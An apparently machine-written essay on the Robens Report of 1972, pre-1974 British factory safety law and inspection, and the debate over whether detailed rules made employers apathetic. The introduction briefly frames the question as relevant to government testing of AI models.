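# The Robens Report's argument that rules and inspectors made employers apathetic about safety, and whether it applies to government testing of AI

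## British workplace safety law before 1972 and the committee that reviewed it

A British committee of inquiry under Lord Robens published *Safety and Health at Work*, usually called the Robens Report, in July 1972. The Committee had spent two years examining why about a thousand people a year still died at work after more than a century and a half of factory law. It mainly blamed apathy, which it said the law itself sustained because employers and workers had come to see safety as a matter of official rules and inspectors. Parliament based the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 largely on that reasoning. Government testing of advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities raises a similar worry, that a company may take less care if it believes an official body is checking its product. How serious that worry is depends partly on whether the Committee was right about factories, and judging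 that requires some knowledge of the system it criticised.

### How the law grew

The first factory Act, of 1802, limited the working hours of apprentices in cotton mills and set very general standards for heating, lighting and ventilation. It relied on visitors appointed by local magistrates to enforce it, and it largely failed. According to *Safety and Health at Work* (Lord Robens and colleagues, 1972), most magistrates took no interest in factories or were too close to the mill owners. The more effective Act of 1833 provided for four inspectors who answered to central government, could enter any mill and had powers like those of a magistrate. In 1844 Parliament added the first duty to fence machinery, having recognised that women could be injured when moving parts caught their clothing.

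The early factory laws concerned textiles. Pottery and match-making came under the law in 1864, and foundries and blast furnaces in 1867. Mines had had their own legislation since 1842. Explosives followed in 1875, petroleum in 1928, farms in the 1950s, nuclear installations in 1959, and most offices and shops only in 1963. From the 1890s the Home Secretary could also write special regulations for particular industrial processes, and the law grew more detailed. Much of the legislation followed disasters. For example, a mill fire in Keighley that killed eight people shaped the fire provisions of the 1959 Factories Act. In 1910 the economist Sidney Webb had described the method as "each successive statute aimed at remedying a single ascertained evil."

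By 1970 Britain had nine groups of workplace safety Acts, covering factories, commercial premises, mines and quarries, agriculture, explosives, petroleum, nuclear installations, radioactive substances, and works emitting noxious gases, with nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. In England alone, five government departments and seven inspectorates administered these laws, and local authorities also did much of the work.

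The boundaries between them could be absurd. Factory inspectors enforced the rules on steam boilers in factories, but if a boiler blew up, the owner also had to report it to a different department, whose own inspectors investigated. At Dudgeons Wharf, where contractors were demolishing empty oil tanks, the fire brigade thought the site might legally be a factory and therefore a matter for the Factory Inspectorate. The factory inspector who came was unsure whether the Factories Act or the construction regulations applied, and asked a superior. The question was still unsettled two weeks later, when there was an explosion. The Committee complained that officials had to spend time on which law applied when the urgent question was which expert should advise, though it did not suggest that the legal confusion had caused the explosion.

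A chemical works might answer to several inspectorates at once, while a hospital or a school answered to none. The Committee, using a Department of Employment estimate, put the number of people working at premises outside all safety legislation at about five million. *Accidents and Apathy*, by the historian Christopher Sirrs (2015), puts it at some 8 million, almost a third of the workforce, and his *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (2016) gives a range of 5 to 8 million. The higher number comes from the Health and Safety Commission, which the 1974 Act created. In June 1975 Harold Walker, answering for the Employment Secretary, told Parliament that the Commission estimated the Act had brought in nearly 8 million additional people (Hansard, 1975). He added that many of them worked in itinerant jobs. The figures probably differ because the Committee counted people at unregulated premises, whereas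 the Commission counted everyone the Act covered for the first time, including those with no fixed premises.

### What the rules required

Barbara Castle, the minister responsible for employment from 1968 to 1970, described the existing law to the Commons as a series of standards requiring occupiers or employers to provide "certain minimal conditions" (Hansard, 1970). Most of these standards were prescriptive, meaning they stated the precaution to take. In *The Health and Safety at Work Act, 40 years on*, the historian Mike Esbester (2014) mentions rules that specified even the size of the guards on particular machines.

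Machine guarding shows both the strength and the weakness of this style. Section 14 of the Factories Act 1961 required dangerous machine parts to be fenced. The factory's occupier was the duty holder, the person or organisation on whom the law places a safety duty. An inspector could walk in and see whether the fence was there. But the courts had held since 1897 that the duty was to keep the operator's body out of the machine, not to stop fragments from flying out. An occupier could therefore comply with section 14 even if a machine threw pieces of metal across the workshop, though an injured worker might still sue for negligence.

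A goal-setting duty states the result and lets the duty holder choose the means. The 1974 Act later required every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", a duty that Commercial Motor's *The responsibilities of employers* set out for the haulage trade. The phrase requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Such a duty covers the flying metal as well as the moving part. The employer has to find the hazard and then decide whether to use a guard, a screen or a different machine. The inspector's job becomes harder because the inspector has to judge that decision.

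### What a factory inspector did

The Factory Inspectorate was the oldest and largest of the seven, with over two-thirds of all full-time central inspectors. It had grown from four men in 1833 to 152 inspectors in 1902 and over 700 by 1971. About 450 of these were general inspectors, who worked from district offices with support from specialists in mechanical, chemical, electrical and civil engineering. A general inspector's main task was the general inspection, a visit to check a whole workplace against the rules. Inspectors also made visits to follow up faults, investigate accidents and complaints, or deal with special problems.

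The general inspectors had about 400,000 premises to cover and aimed to give each factory a general inspection at least once every four years. Each inspector was responsible for nearly 900 premises and would have needed to make about 220 general inspections a year, or nearly one every working day, not counting visits prompted by accidents or complaints. Other inspectorates made visits at very different intervals, as these figures from the Committee show.

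| Inspectorate | Department | Inspectors, about 1971 | Usual frequency of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | Employment | Over 700, of whom about 450 general | At least once in four years |
| Mines and quarries | Trade and Industry | 135 | Some mines as often as weekly |
| Agriculture (England and Wales) | Agriculture | 44, plus some 420 part-time field officers | At least once in four years |
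| Explosives | Home Office | 9 | Explosives factories about yearly, licensed magazines every two years |
| Nuclear installations | Trade and Industry | About 70 | Most sites monthly |
| Alkali and clean air (England and Wales) | Environment | 36 | From twice a year to every six weeks or so |
| Radiochemical (England and Wales) | Environment | 6 | Not stated |

The nuclear inspectorate had more than two inspectors for each of the 29 licensed nuclear sites. When people in 1970 argued about "inspection", they mostly meant inspection of factories, which inspectors rarely visited. The practical case against trying to watch everything was strong for factories but much weaker for nuclear sites, which the state was already watching closely.

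Factory inspectors could prosecute but mostly preferred to persuade employers to comply. Sirrs, drawing on the historian Peter Bartrip, traces this habit to the nineteenth century, when inspectors were few, many offending mill owners were magistrates, and the Home Office disliked conflict. By 1970 the preference had become something like a doctrine, and inspectors saw themselves as advisers who could prosecute if necessary.

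### Why the government called an inquiry

Each year about 1,000 people were killed at work, about half a million were injured, and 23 million working days were lost to injury and industrial disease. The average death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the years 1961 to 1970. Britain also compared well with most industrial countries, though the Committee warned that national statistics were hard to compare. But officials worried that progress might have stopped.

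The evidence that safety had stopped improving was mixed. Reported accidents under the Factories Act rose from about 193,000 in 1961 to 322,000 in 1969, with a jump of almost a third in 1964 alone. Nobody knew quite why, though Sirrs lists better reporting, rising industrial output and the severe winter of 1962–63 among the contributing causes. When the Ministry of Labour compared the figures with claims for injury benefit in 1962, it found that employers were reporting fewer than 60 per cent of the accidents they should have. A second survey two years later found 40 per cent still missing. Because the two results were so similar, better reporting seems unlikely to explain the whole of the 1964 jump. But with about two in five accidents missing, the figures are weak evidence for any trend.

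Deaths are much harder to hide, and here the Committee saw "no unequivocally clear trend" over the decade. That was a rather gloomy reading of its own table, in which recorded deaths fell by a third, from 1,463 in 1961 to 985 in 1970. But more than 70 per cent of the fall came from mines and quarries, railways, and merchant and fishing crews, and coal mining at least was a shrinking industry. In factories proper, deaths changed little: 368 in 1961, 372 in 1966 and 325 in 1970. The Factory Inspectorate's authorised staff grew by more than half over the decade. These figures are consistent with the inspectors' own suspicion that the old methods were achieving less and less, but they don't show how many deaths there would have been without the extra staff.

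There were also newer dangers. Asbestosis killed 112 people in 1968. Firms were bringing new chemicals into use faster than anyone could study them, and were storing explosive and flammable materials in larger quantities than the older Acts were written to cover.

The government had already tried to revise the law. In 1967 the Ministry of Labour began consulting on changes to the two largest Acts, one covering factories and the other offices and shops. By 1969 unions and employers had reached little agreement, and the plan lapsed. According to David Ashton (2022), in *Why Robens?*, it had become clear that the revision would produce fundamentally the same kind of law. Castle meanwhile introduced a narrower bill to give unions the right to appoint safety representatives. A survey by the Factory Inspectorate had found that only 47 per cent of factories with more than 50 workers had any joint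 committee concerned with safety. The bill was lost when Parliament dissolved for the 1970 election.

### Lord Robens and his Committee

Castle appointed the Committee on 29 May 1970. She wanted a small group because she thought it would work quickly and reach conclusions that both unions and employers could accept. Its seven members were Robens, George Beeby from industry, Sydney Robinson from the unions, the Conservative MP Mervyn Pike, the management consultant Anne Shaw, the radiologist Sir Brian Windeyer and the law professor John Wood, who was vice-chairman. The Conservatives won the election a few weeks later and left the Committee in place. In December a minister told MPs that any major legislation "must await" its report (Hansard 1970).

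The members took written submissions from 183 organisations and individuals and visited factories, mines and farms with inspectors. They also travelled to Canada, West Germany, Sweden and the United States. Civil servants on loan ran the secretariat, and the Department of Employment, which included the Factory Inspectorate, supplied several of the first background papers. Sirrs, who went through the Committee's files, concluded that the department's view of the problem strongly influenced the Committee from the start. The Committee's agreement with the inspectors is therefore not entirely independent confirmation of their view.

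Robens had been a trade union official, a Labour MP from 1945 and, briefly in 1951, Minister of Labour. In 1960 he left Parliament to chair the National Coal Board, the state body that ran almost all of Britain's coal mines. His career made him seem an obvious choice to lead the review, and Victor Feather, head of the Trades Union Congress, suggested him.

The objection to appointing Robens was Aberfan. In October 1966 a tip of colliery waste slid down a mountainside onto that South Wales village and killed 144 people. The tip belonged to the Coal Board. Robens was slow to go to the site, and he blamed "natural unknown springs" beneath the tip, though later evidence showed that the springs were common knowledge. The tribunal of inquiry was highly critical of the Board and of Robens, partly because the Board took so long to admit liability. Ashton quotes Iain McLean, a professor who studied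 the Aberfan papers after their release in 1997, as calling the later appointment "beyond satire". Feather's support suggests that the unions, at least, still trusted Robens. Parliament responded to Aberfan by passing the Mines and Quarries (Tips) Act 1969, another statute aimed at a single hazard.

Robens had partly made up his mind before he took the job. In *Human Engineering*, a short book he published in 1970, he argued that statutory regulation encouraged people to think of safety as the government's responsibility. He wrote that the need for inspectors and enforcement would "virtually disappear" once wise managements treated safety as part of efficiency.

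## The Committee's argument, step by step

By 1972 Robens's old complaint had become a theory of why accidents happen. The Committee wrote that "the most important single reason for accidents at work is apathy", by which it meant a lack of active interest in safety from the boardroom to the shop floor. It blamed this on circumstances that gave managers and workers little reason to think about safety, not on indifference to suffering, and it thought the law made the problem worse.

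Serious accidents are rare in any one person's experience. At the average death rate for factories in the 1960s, a factory with 500 employees could expect one death about every 44 years, so a manager might spend a whole career there without seeing one. Industrial disease is even easier to overlook, because it may appear only long after the exposure that caused it. People react strongly to a disaster in the news, but the Committee thought safety depended mainly on what individuals did from day to day, and daily work rarely gave them cause for alarm. Awareness therefore had to come from other sources, such as training, better information, joint work between managers and employees or, where necessary, legal sanctions.

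The Committee thought the existing law weakened that pressure. It said the sheer mass of Acts and regulations had an "unfortunate and all-pervading psychological effect". People had come to think of safety as primarily a matter of "detailed rules imposed by external agencies". In the Committee's view, nothing would cure the apathy while they believed that ever more regulations and inspectors could keep them safe.

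Managers and workers therefore relied too much on the state and too little on their own efforts. But accidents happened on the shop floor every day, and only influences present there every day could prevent them. A factory inspector who made one general inspection in four years was there on roughly one working day in a thousand. The Committee concluded that there were "severe practical limits" to what "negative regulation by external agencies" could achieve, and called this its most fundamental conclusion. It wanted a more effectively self-regulating system, in which firms would systematically manage their own risks within a legal framework, supported by inspectors.

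The Committee's argument is more persuasive if one imagines a fairly conscientious manager. The Committee never put it quite this way, but its critics have to answer this version. The manager has little time and treats the Factories Act as the best available list of what matters. The machines are fenced, the lighting is adequate and the inspector leaves satisfied. But the list covers little of what injures people in that factory, and nobody has told the manager to find out what does. As the law grows, the manager becomes more confident that somebody competent has thought about the dangers. That confidence is partly misplaced, because the law changed slowly. New regulations under the two largest Acts took an average of five years to get from first draft to law, and one set took fifteen. Regulations from 1921 still covered a way of making lead compounds that nobody used any more. So a firm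 can comply honestly and still miss its main risks, and adding rules may make it less likely to look for them.

### Four claims in one

Several different complaints run together in this reasoning, and they have different remedies.

| Claim | What goes wrong | Would more inspectors cure it? | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement of responsibility | A firm does less about a risk because it believes an outside body is dealing with it | No, and they might make it worse | Make the firm's own duty unmistakable |
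| The legal minimum becomes the target | A firm does what the law requires and stops there | No, but more firms would reach the minimum | Broad duties, and codes that go beyond a fixed minimum |
| Rules address the wrong causes | A firm complies and people still get hurt in ways that no rule covers | Only if inspectors could look beyond the rules | Law that also covers training, supervision and organisation |
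| Inspectors are too few | Firms break the rules and nobody notices | Yes | More inspectors, or better choice of where to send them |

The shortage of inspectors is the easiest point to accept, but it supports the Committee's theory least. When witnesses asked for rigorous enforcement, the Committee answered that there were far too many workplaces and regulations. It quoted the Chief Inspector of Factories, who thought putting a permanent inspector in every works was as unthinkable as making every fifth car a police car. A more realistic alternative to one visit every four years was one visit a year, which at the existing workload would have taken about 1,800 general inspectors instead of 450. This would have been expensive, but hardly unthinkable. The Committee also said that rigorous enforcement would be undesirable even if it were possible. To support that, it needed at least one of its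 other claims to be true.

The complaint about wrong causes is about what the rules covered. Most of them dealt with physical things such as guards, lighting and ventilation, and inspectors had no authority to go further, so more inspectors enforcing the same rules would have missed much of the problem. But the Committee also wanted to give inspectors a broad mandate to look at how a firm organised safety, and under such a law extra inspectors could have been quite useful. The complaint therefore supports changing the rules, but is only a weak argument against inspection.

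Robens had made the point about minimum standards most plainly in *Human Engineering*, where he complained that employers had their attention "constantly directed to the minimum requirements of the law" (quoted in Ashton). According to Sirrs, the British Employers' Confederation made a similar argument in the 1960s, objecting that compulsory safety committees would encourage firms to meet legal requirements instead of exceeding them. The Committee preferred voluntary codes of practice partly because they could go beyond a minimum.

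More inspectors would not remove this problem, since a firm that aims only for the legal minimum has no reason to exceed it, however often inspectors visit. But this probably wasn't the main trouble in 1970. Factory inspectors told the Committee that a visit nearly always revealed several breaches of the law. If that was right, many firms had not even reached the minimum, and an inspectorate that got them there would have done a lot of good.

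Of the four claims, only displacement of responsibility gives a reason to expect harm from more inspection. The more often an inspector visits a factory, the more reasonable it is to assume that the inspector would have noticed anything seriously wrong. But the effect depends on how the inspector responds to faults. If the inspector explains how to fix a fault, the owner may well leave the next one for the next visit, whereas a heavy fine for missing the fault would give the owner a reason to start looking.

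The Committee did not separate these cases. British employers had little experience of strict enforcement. In 1970 factory inspectors made about 300,000 visits and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences. Any reliance on inspectors had developed under a system of advice and persuasion, so it is weak evidence of what strict enforcement would do.

It is also unclear why managers would rely on rules they could not understand and inspectors they hardly ever met. The Committee itself said that the law was largely unintelligible to the people it was supposed to influence, and that routine inspections tended to be "brief, superficial and usually unproductive". The best reply is that managers may rely on official oversight because they mistakenly believe it works. A manager who wrongly assumes that the Inspectorate is keeping the workplace safe may take less care than one who knows that nobody is watching.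 On this view, displacement does most damage where oversight looks much more thorough than it is. This makes the theory coherent, but the Committee offered no evidence that managers held such beliefs about inspectors.

### Safety officers and licences

The same worry appears in two less familiar parts of the Robens Report. Some witnesses wanted the law to make every firm above a certain size appoint a safety officer. The Committee replied that it was difficult to make firms choose suitable people, and warned that a compulsory appointment "can sometimes lead others to act as though their own responsibilities" had decreased. Shipbuilding and construction already had limited requirements of this kind. The Committee thought the results were not particularly encouraging, but gave no figures.

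If the Committee was right about safety officers, who work for the firm, displacement can occur wherever a person or body appears to have taken charge of a risk. A company's own safety department could therefore have the same effect as a government inspector. This weakens the case for simply moving responsibility from government to industry, because the firm would still have to stop its managers from leaving safety to a specialist. The Committee saw this and insisted that line managers remain directly responsible for safety, with the safety officer as their adviser.

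The Committee used the argument again when it discussed licensing, under which an activity may not start or continue without the state's permission. Many witnesses wanted much more licensing, and some wanted to license every works manager. The Committee objected that general criteria would mean little across very different workplaces, and that such a system would need a lot of staff. Its last objection was that relying too much on licensing might encourage the idea that control was mainly the licensing authority's job, when it belonged to those who created the risks. A licence seems more likely than an ordinary inspection to encourage this idea, because the authority has said that the activity may go ahead.

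Both passages are worded cautiously. The Committee says that a compulsory appointment "can sometimes" have the bad effect and that licensing "might tend to". It did not reject either measure outright. It wanted powers to require safety officers in particular industries where this might help, and it would have kept licensing for especially hazardous plants and materials. Here the Committee treats displacement as one drawback among several to weigh against the benefits of a control, which is easier to defend than the sweeping statement that the mass of law had conditioned everybody.

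### The evidence the Committee had

The Committee's best figures are on the causes of accidents. About four-fifths of the accidents reported under the Factories Act were what inspectors called common accidents, in which people were hurt handling materials, falling, walking into things, misusing hand tools or being struck by falling objects. The Committee had heard that "perhaps only one in six" of these involved a breach of a specific regulation. It also cited a 1966 survey in which factory inspectors monitored 140 construction sites for six months. The sites had 270 reportable accidents, and the inspectors attributed only 50 of them, or 19 per cent, to clear breaches. They thought extra regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

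These figures support the claim that the rules missed most of the remaining causes, but they don't show that the rules were useless. Suppose a district once had 100 machine injuries and 100 falls a year, and its fencing rules then prevented 90 of the machine injuries. It would now have 110 accidents, and even if every remaining machine injury involved a missing guard, only one accident in eleven would involve a breach. The rules would look almost irrelevant because they had already prevented most machine injuries. The Committee quoted a similar point from the Chief Inspector's report for 1969, that physical safeguards were already preventing a very large number of the accidents they could readily prevent.

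The one-in-six figure also covers only common accidents, so it may be weak evidence about deaths or industrial disease. And a count of breaches depends on the law in force. An employer who failed to train a worker or keep a site tidy might have broken no specific regulation in 1966, but could have broken a broader duty to provide a safe system of work.

The same report includes figures that count against this argument. In 1965 the government introduced detailed regulations for power presses, where accidents often led to amputations. Reported accidents at the presses fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971, a drop of 68 per cent. The Committee admitted that this was strong evidence, though not proof, that statutory regulations could work in certain circumstances. The drop is hard to reconcile with a general theory that more detailed law makes people less careful.

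The Committee's only evidence of displacement was testimony and impressions. It said it had often met the habit of looking to external rules during the inquiry, and gave the example of witnesses who thought standards would rise if inspectors visited more often. But those witnesses may have been right, and treating their proposal as a symptom of the problem assumes the point in dispute.

The visits to good firms were more informative. One firm's board had introduced monthly safety meetings in every department, safety audits, strict permits for dangerous work and a bonus for new recruits who passed a safety test. Its accident rate was about one-fifth of its industry's average. The Committee had also heard of dramatic improvements after safety programmes at Esso's Fawley refinery and British Leyland's Longbridge car works. These cases suggest that management matters a great deal, although the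 Committee did not say how the firms had compared with others before their programmes began. They also show that firms could build excellent safety systems under the existing mass of regulations.

None of this evidence compares similar firms under more and less inspection. To test displacement, a researcher would need two groups of firms with similar work, size and past records, one of which was inspected more often for reasons unrelated to its safety. The researcher would then have to measure both accidents and what each firm did for itself, such as how much it spent on training or how often its managers checked for hazards. If the theory were right, the more heavily inspected firms would make less effort of their own. The 1966 survey could not show this because inspectors watched all 140 sites, which left no less-watched group to compare, and they classified accidents without measuring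 the contractors' effort.

The Committee could have compared industries that were inspected at different rates. Inspectors visited some pits weekly, far more often than they visited most factories. On a simple version of the theory, mine managers should have been among the most apathetic in Britain. Yet the Committee found very close co-operation in the mines between managers, government inspectors and the workers' own inspectors, who had made over 5,500 inspections of coal mines in 1970. Mines differ from factories in many ways, above all in how obvious the danger is, so the comparison is only weak evidence against the theory, but the Committee did not discuss it. It also did not commission research on the question. Its eleven reviews of research covered subjects from safety propaganda to the effect of wages on accidents, and none had inspection as its stated subject.

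In one case, pressure from the state increased employers' voluntary effort. In 1966 the Ministry of Labour warned employers that it would seek powers to require joint safety committees if they did not set up enough of their own. Over the next three years the number of factories with such committees rose from 5,826 to more than 9,400. Sirrs concludes that voluntary efforts alone had failed and had needed the threat of legislation. But setting up a committee does not in itself make a factory safer, and the ministry was threatening a law about organisation, not further detailed rules.

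### Where the idea came from

Much of the theory came from the inspectors themselves. In his report for 1961, the Chief Inspector of Factories, T. W. McCullough, complained that many employers appeared to rely on inspectors to deal with safety problems in their workplaces. This is probably the most direct testimony for displacement, and McCullough was in a position to know. But he could not observe what those employers would have done without inspectors, and some might have done nothing.

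Over the 1960s the inspectors grew more convinced that law could do little about the accidents that remained. McCullough's successor, R. K. Christy, argued that most common accidents happened in circumstances that legislation could not easily control. The idea that inspectors should mainly encourage firms to manage themselves was much older. The Committee traced it to the first alkali inspector, who policed fumes from chemical works and wrote about industrial self-regulation in the 1870s.

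Sirrs shows how these views reached the Committee. John Plumbe, then Chief Inspector, told it in July 1970, a month after its first meeting, that enforcement was bringing diminishing returns and that more prosecutions would reduce the public impact of each one. By November the secretariat was reporting the Factory Inspectorate's belief that a mass of detailed law might inhibit "the natural development of self-help". The published argument about the psychological effect of too much law closely resembles that belief. Sirrs found no sign that the Committee had critically examined Plumbe's view of prosecution.

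The Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' body, made the related argument that the growth of detailed law had obscured the basic duty of care that everyone already owed under the common law. It wanted a new Act to put general duties first. Employers had an interest in fewer detailed rules and fewer prosecutions. They may still have been right, but their agreement with the inspectors is weaker evidence than it would be if it went against their interests.

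Robens already held similar views. In *Human Engineering* he had also written that the existing law provoked "resentment and resistance" among employers, and he had favoured safety committees of managers and workers as the best way to reduce accidents. Ashton thinks the Committee's questionnaire for witnesses gave some indication of where it was heading. For example, the Committee asked whether present arrangements put the right responsibilities in the right places. But Ashton stresses that the final report was a collective product and reflected widely shared thinking.

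The timing suggests that later evidence did little to shape the Committee's central idea. The minutes that Sirrs examined show that by January 1971, two months before its overseas visits began, the Committee had already decided on a single comprehensive Act, a new emphasis on attitudes and responsibility, and the limits of what legislation could achieve. This is not evidence against the theory, since experienced inspectors may well have understood factories better than anyone else.

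### What the Committee proposed

The Committee directed its complaint about apathy mainly at employers. If apathy was the greatest obstacle, it said, "employers must first look to their own attitudes". Directors had the power and the money to act, and junior managers would follow their example. Some critics thought "apathy" meant careless workers, and Robens had given them some reason to. In *Human Engineering*, as Ashton notes, he wrote that "very often the incapacitated man is responsible for his own personal tragedy". The Committee wanted one director in each firm to be responsible for safety. It also wanted the law to make employers consult their workers, make all but the smallest firms write down a safety policy, and make companies publish their accident figures in the directors' annual report. So it believed that law could change attitudes, but it objected to law that listed precautions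 and left managers with nothing to decide.

The Committee wanted to keep the inspectors and combine most of the separate inspectorates into one body. Advice would be the "leading edge" of the inspectors' work, and they would try to raise standards above the legal minimum. They would use accident figures and local knowledge to choose which workplaces to visit, instead of visiting all of them regularly, and would study some sites in much greater depth. Some firms would see an inspector less often. The Committee gave no evidence for its view that occasional spot checks would monitor these firms as effectively as regular general visits.

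The Committee's emphasis on advice conflicts somewhat with its fear that inspectors displace employers' own efforts. If employers already left safety to inspectors who mostly gave advice, a better advisory service might encourage them to leave even more. The Committee partly addressed this by saying that inspectors should not provide services that employers could provide or pay for themselves. It also rejected some witnesses' suggestion to separate advice from enforcement, saying the two were inseparable parts of an inspector's job. Employers would therefore be taking advice from someone who could also take enforcement action.

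The Committee was tougher on sanctions than its reputation suggests. The average fine for safety and health offences under the Factories Act in 1970 was £40, which it thought even the smallest firm would hardly feel. It recommended much higher maximum fines, and still higher ones for repeated offences. But it would have reserved prosecution for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences that had caused serious injury or could have done so. Most breaches, it argued, came from oversight, ignorance or inefficiency, and a criminal trial long after the event did little to correct them.

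For these ordinary cases it proposed two new powers that inspectors could use without first going to court:

- An improvement notice would name the faults and set a deadline for correcting them. The employer would have about a week to appeal to an industrial tribunal. An employer who neither appealed successfully nor complied would face a fine for every day after the deadline.
- A prohibition notice would forbid the use of a machine, process or building if the employer missed the deadline. Where the danger was imminent, the ban would apply at once.

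The Committee illustrated the need for quicker action with the case of a London asbestos firm. Factory inspectors visited the firm many times between 1953 and 1968 and knew that conditions were bad. They successfully prosecuted it in 1964, but apparently never asked a court to order improvements. Several employees later won very substantial damages for asbestosis. The Committee blamed the failure to seek a court order on the narrowness of the inspectors' powers and their unfamiliarity with them. Whatever the reason, the inspectors put very little pressure on the firm despite visiting it often, which is a different problem from too much regulation.

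The Committee knew that some people would read its proposals as a relaxation of control. It wrote, "We are not advocating a slacker approach", and said that fewer routine rules would free officials to concentrate on serious dangers. It made no recommendation on how many inspectors there should be. It thought that reorganising about 1,000 of them would be difficult enough without significantly increasing their number.

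## The opposing view: too little enforcement, not too much law

The Committee's refusal to ask for more inspectors dismayed people who thought weak enforcement was the main problem. In the first Commons debate on the Robens Report, in May 1973, the Labour backbencher Neil Kinnock asked for an inspectorate four or five times as large (Hansard, 1973). Kinnock, whose father, grandfather and uncles had all suffered industrial injuries or diseases, agreed that industry was apathetic, but said that blaming the law for this was like saying that "the crutch has made the cripple". He argued that "apathy in the short term is a great deal cheaper than action", because precautions slowed production and required equipment, supervision and specialist staff, while the penalties for going without them were trivial.

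Sirrs traces a line of hostile commentary back to the same year. Anthony Woolf called his article in the *Industrial Law Journal* "Robens Report—The Wrong Approach", and Theo Nichols and Pete Armstrong called their book on industrial accidents *Safety or Profit*. Kinnock's version of the argument can be put in economic terms, though he didn't do so. A firm that looks only at its own costs will take a precaution if the precaution costs less than the penalties and accident losses the firm can expect without it. If inspectors rarely prosecute, fines are small and somebody else pays for most injuries, the firm will do very little, however many rules there are.

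### What breaking the law cost

Factory inspectors found breaches on almost every visit, but according to the Robens Report they made about 300,000 visits in 1970 and prosecuted only 2,940 offences under the Factories Act. Even if the average visit had revealed only one breach, inspectors would have prosecuted about one in a hundred of the breaches they found. With an average fine of £40, the expected fine for a breach they had found would have been about 40p.

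If every prosecution had succeeded, the year's fines under the Act would have come to about £118,000, or roughly 60p for each of Britain's 198,000 or so factories. The Committee estimated that work accidents cost the nation about £200 million a year. Magistrates could impose fines of up to £300 for some offences, but they rarely imposed the maximum.

Kinnock instead noted that there had been only 1,330 prosecutions in 1971 for 268,000 reported accidents, or about one for every 200. This is a weaker argument, because many accidents involved no breach of a specific rule and most breaches injured nobody. The share of known breaches that inspectors prosecuted is a better measure of how seriously they enforced the law.

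Prosecutions under the other safety laws were rarer still, as the Committee's figures show.

| Law | Offences prosecuted in 1970 |
|---|---|
| Factories Act | 2,940 |
| Offices, Shops and Railway Premises Act | 432 |
| Agricultural safety Acts | 234 |
| Explosives Acts | 30 (convictions) |
| Petroleum Act | 25 (convictions) |
| Mines and Quarries Act | 16 |
| Radioactive Substances Act | 16 |
| Alkali Act | 6 |
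| Nuclear Installations Act | None |

Not all of these numbers support the critics' argument. The mines inspectors, who visited some pits every week, brought none of the 16 mining cases. The National Coal Board brought five, and Scottish prosecutors brought the other 11. Nobody prosecuted a nuclear operator. But a nuclear site could not run without a licence, and a mines inspector could stop dangerous work by issuing a notice. Officials with such powers may seldom need a court, so a low number of prosecutions doesn't prove that enforcement was weak.

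Factory inspectors, however, hardly used the alternatives either. Two sections of the Factories Act let them ask magistrates to stop or correct dangerous work, but they made only twelve such applications nationwide in 1970.

Besides fines, employers faced lawsuits from injured workers, some of whom won large sums. But most employers insured against these claims, and from January 1972 the law required them to. The British Insurance Association told the Committee that its system of premiums was "not designed to be a major incentive" to safe working, although large firms with bad records might pay more. The state scheme for industrial injuries charged employers a flat rate per worker, so a careless firm contributed no more than a careful one of the same size. William Beveridge, whose 1942 report shaped the scheme, had wanted dangerous industries to pay more, but the government of the day refused.

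Kinnock complained, unfairly, that the Committee had avoided seriously considering how compensation affected prevention. The Committee thought compensation lay outside its terms of reference, but it still devoted a chapter to the subject and reported these criticisms at length. It thought contributions that varied with a firm's record would give employers "a tangible incentive" to look at their safety arrangements. Here the Committee, much like Kinnock, treated neglect as a response to costs, but it did not explain how this fitted with its view that too much law was the underlying problem.

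The best evidence against the critics is that accidents were already expensive for employers. The federation of soap, candle and edible fat manufacturers estimated that an accident which kept someone off work cost between £50 and £350, and even the lowest figure was more than the average fine. The Committee thought too few firms had worked out these costs. If that was right, some neglect was a mistake that better accounting might have corrected without more inspectors. But many precautions would still not have paid for themselves, because the firm's costs left out most of what the injured worker lost and what the taxpayer spent on treatment.

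### Inspectors who knew and did not act

Inspectors visited the London asbestos firm for fifteen years and prosecuted it only once, which shows how weak enforcement could be even when the danger was serious. The premises closed in 1968, and former employees didn't win damages until 1970, too late for the cost to change anything there. Since the inspectors had taken the firm to court, it is hard to believe that it neglected the dust because it thought they were dealing with it.

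Some critics thought this restraint had become normal. R. W. Rideout wrote in a research paper for the Committee that the Factory Inspectorate had moved beyond moderate enforcement to "a stage that is not enforcement at all". Kinnock quoted this in the Commons and argued that Britain therefore already had self-regulation. He said enforcement was so lax that offenders "almost have to volunteer to be caught". W. H. Thompson, a solicitor well known among trade unionists, called self-regulation a euphemism for no regulation.

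The Committee also recommended a 1970 field study by W. G. Carson of London University on how inspectors enforced factory law, as a valuable picture of how inspectors saw their own role. According to Sirrs, Carson later argued that keeping the inspectorate separate from the police had encouraged people to see factory offences as a lesser kind of crime. The Committee came close to endorsing that attitude when it said that the traditional ideas of criminal law did not fit most safety offences, which came from carelessness, ignorance or inefficiency. However, careless drivers were taken to court for much the same failings.

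In August 1970, C. R. Dale, speaking for the Trades Union Congress (TUC), told the Committee that there was too little enforcement and that regulation was not excessive. He wanted more inspectors and higher fines, and he wanted to keep detailed laws because general duties would be harder to enforce. Sirrs thinks the Committee dismissed this view quickly. Yet the TUC's head, Victor Feather, called the final report an important step forward, and the TUC joined the Confederation of British Industry (CBI) in urging the government to legislate soon. Sirrs found that public criticism at the time was fairly rare and mostly about particular proposals, so Kinnock's wholesale attack on the report's diagnosis was a minority position.

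Not all inspectors favoured a gentler approach. Bryan Harvey, by then Chief Inspector, wrote in his report for 1971 that perhaps the greatest obstacle to progress was "the sheer indifference of some companies to the safety of their workers". He warned that unless industry made a much greater effort, inspectors would increasingly ask courts to close dangerous plants.

Both sides used the same figure, that there were only 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories. In the Lords in January 1973, according to Hansard, the Liberal peer Lord Avebury took it as proof that inspection could never be the main reason for firms to work safely, because no conceivable increase in inspectors would be enough to police them thoroughly. In the Commons, Labour's Reg Prentice argued that the Inspectorate ought to be much larger, and pointed out that the International Labour Organisation had recommended yearly inspections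 as long ago as 1928. Prentice had the stronger argument, because inspectors could have made breaches expensive without watching every factory all the time. They could have prosecuted more of the breaches they already found, and heavier fines would have made each prosecution a stronger deterrent.

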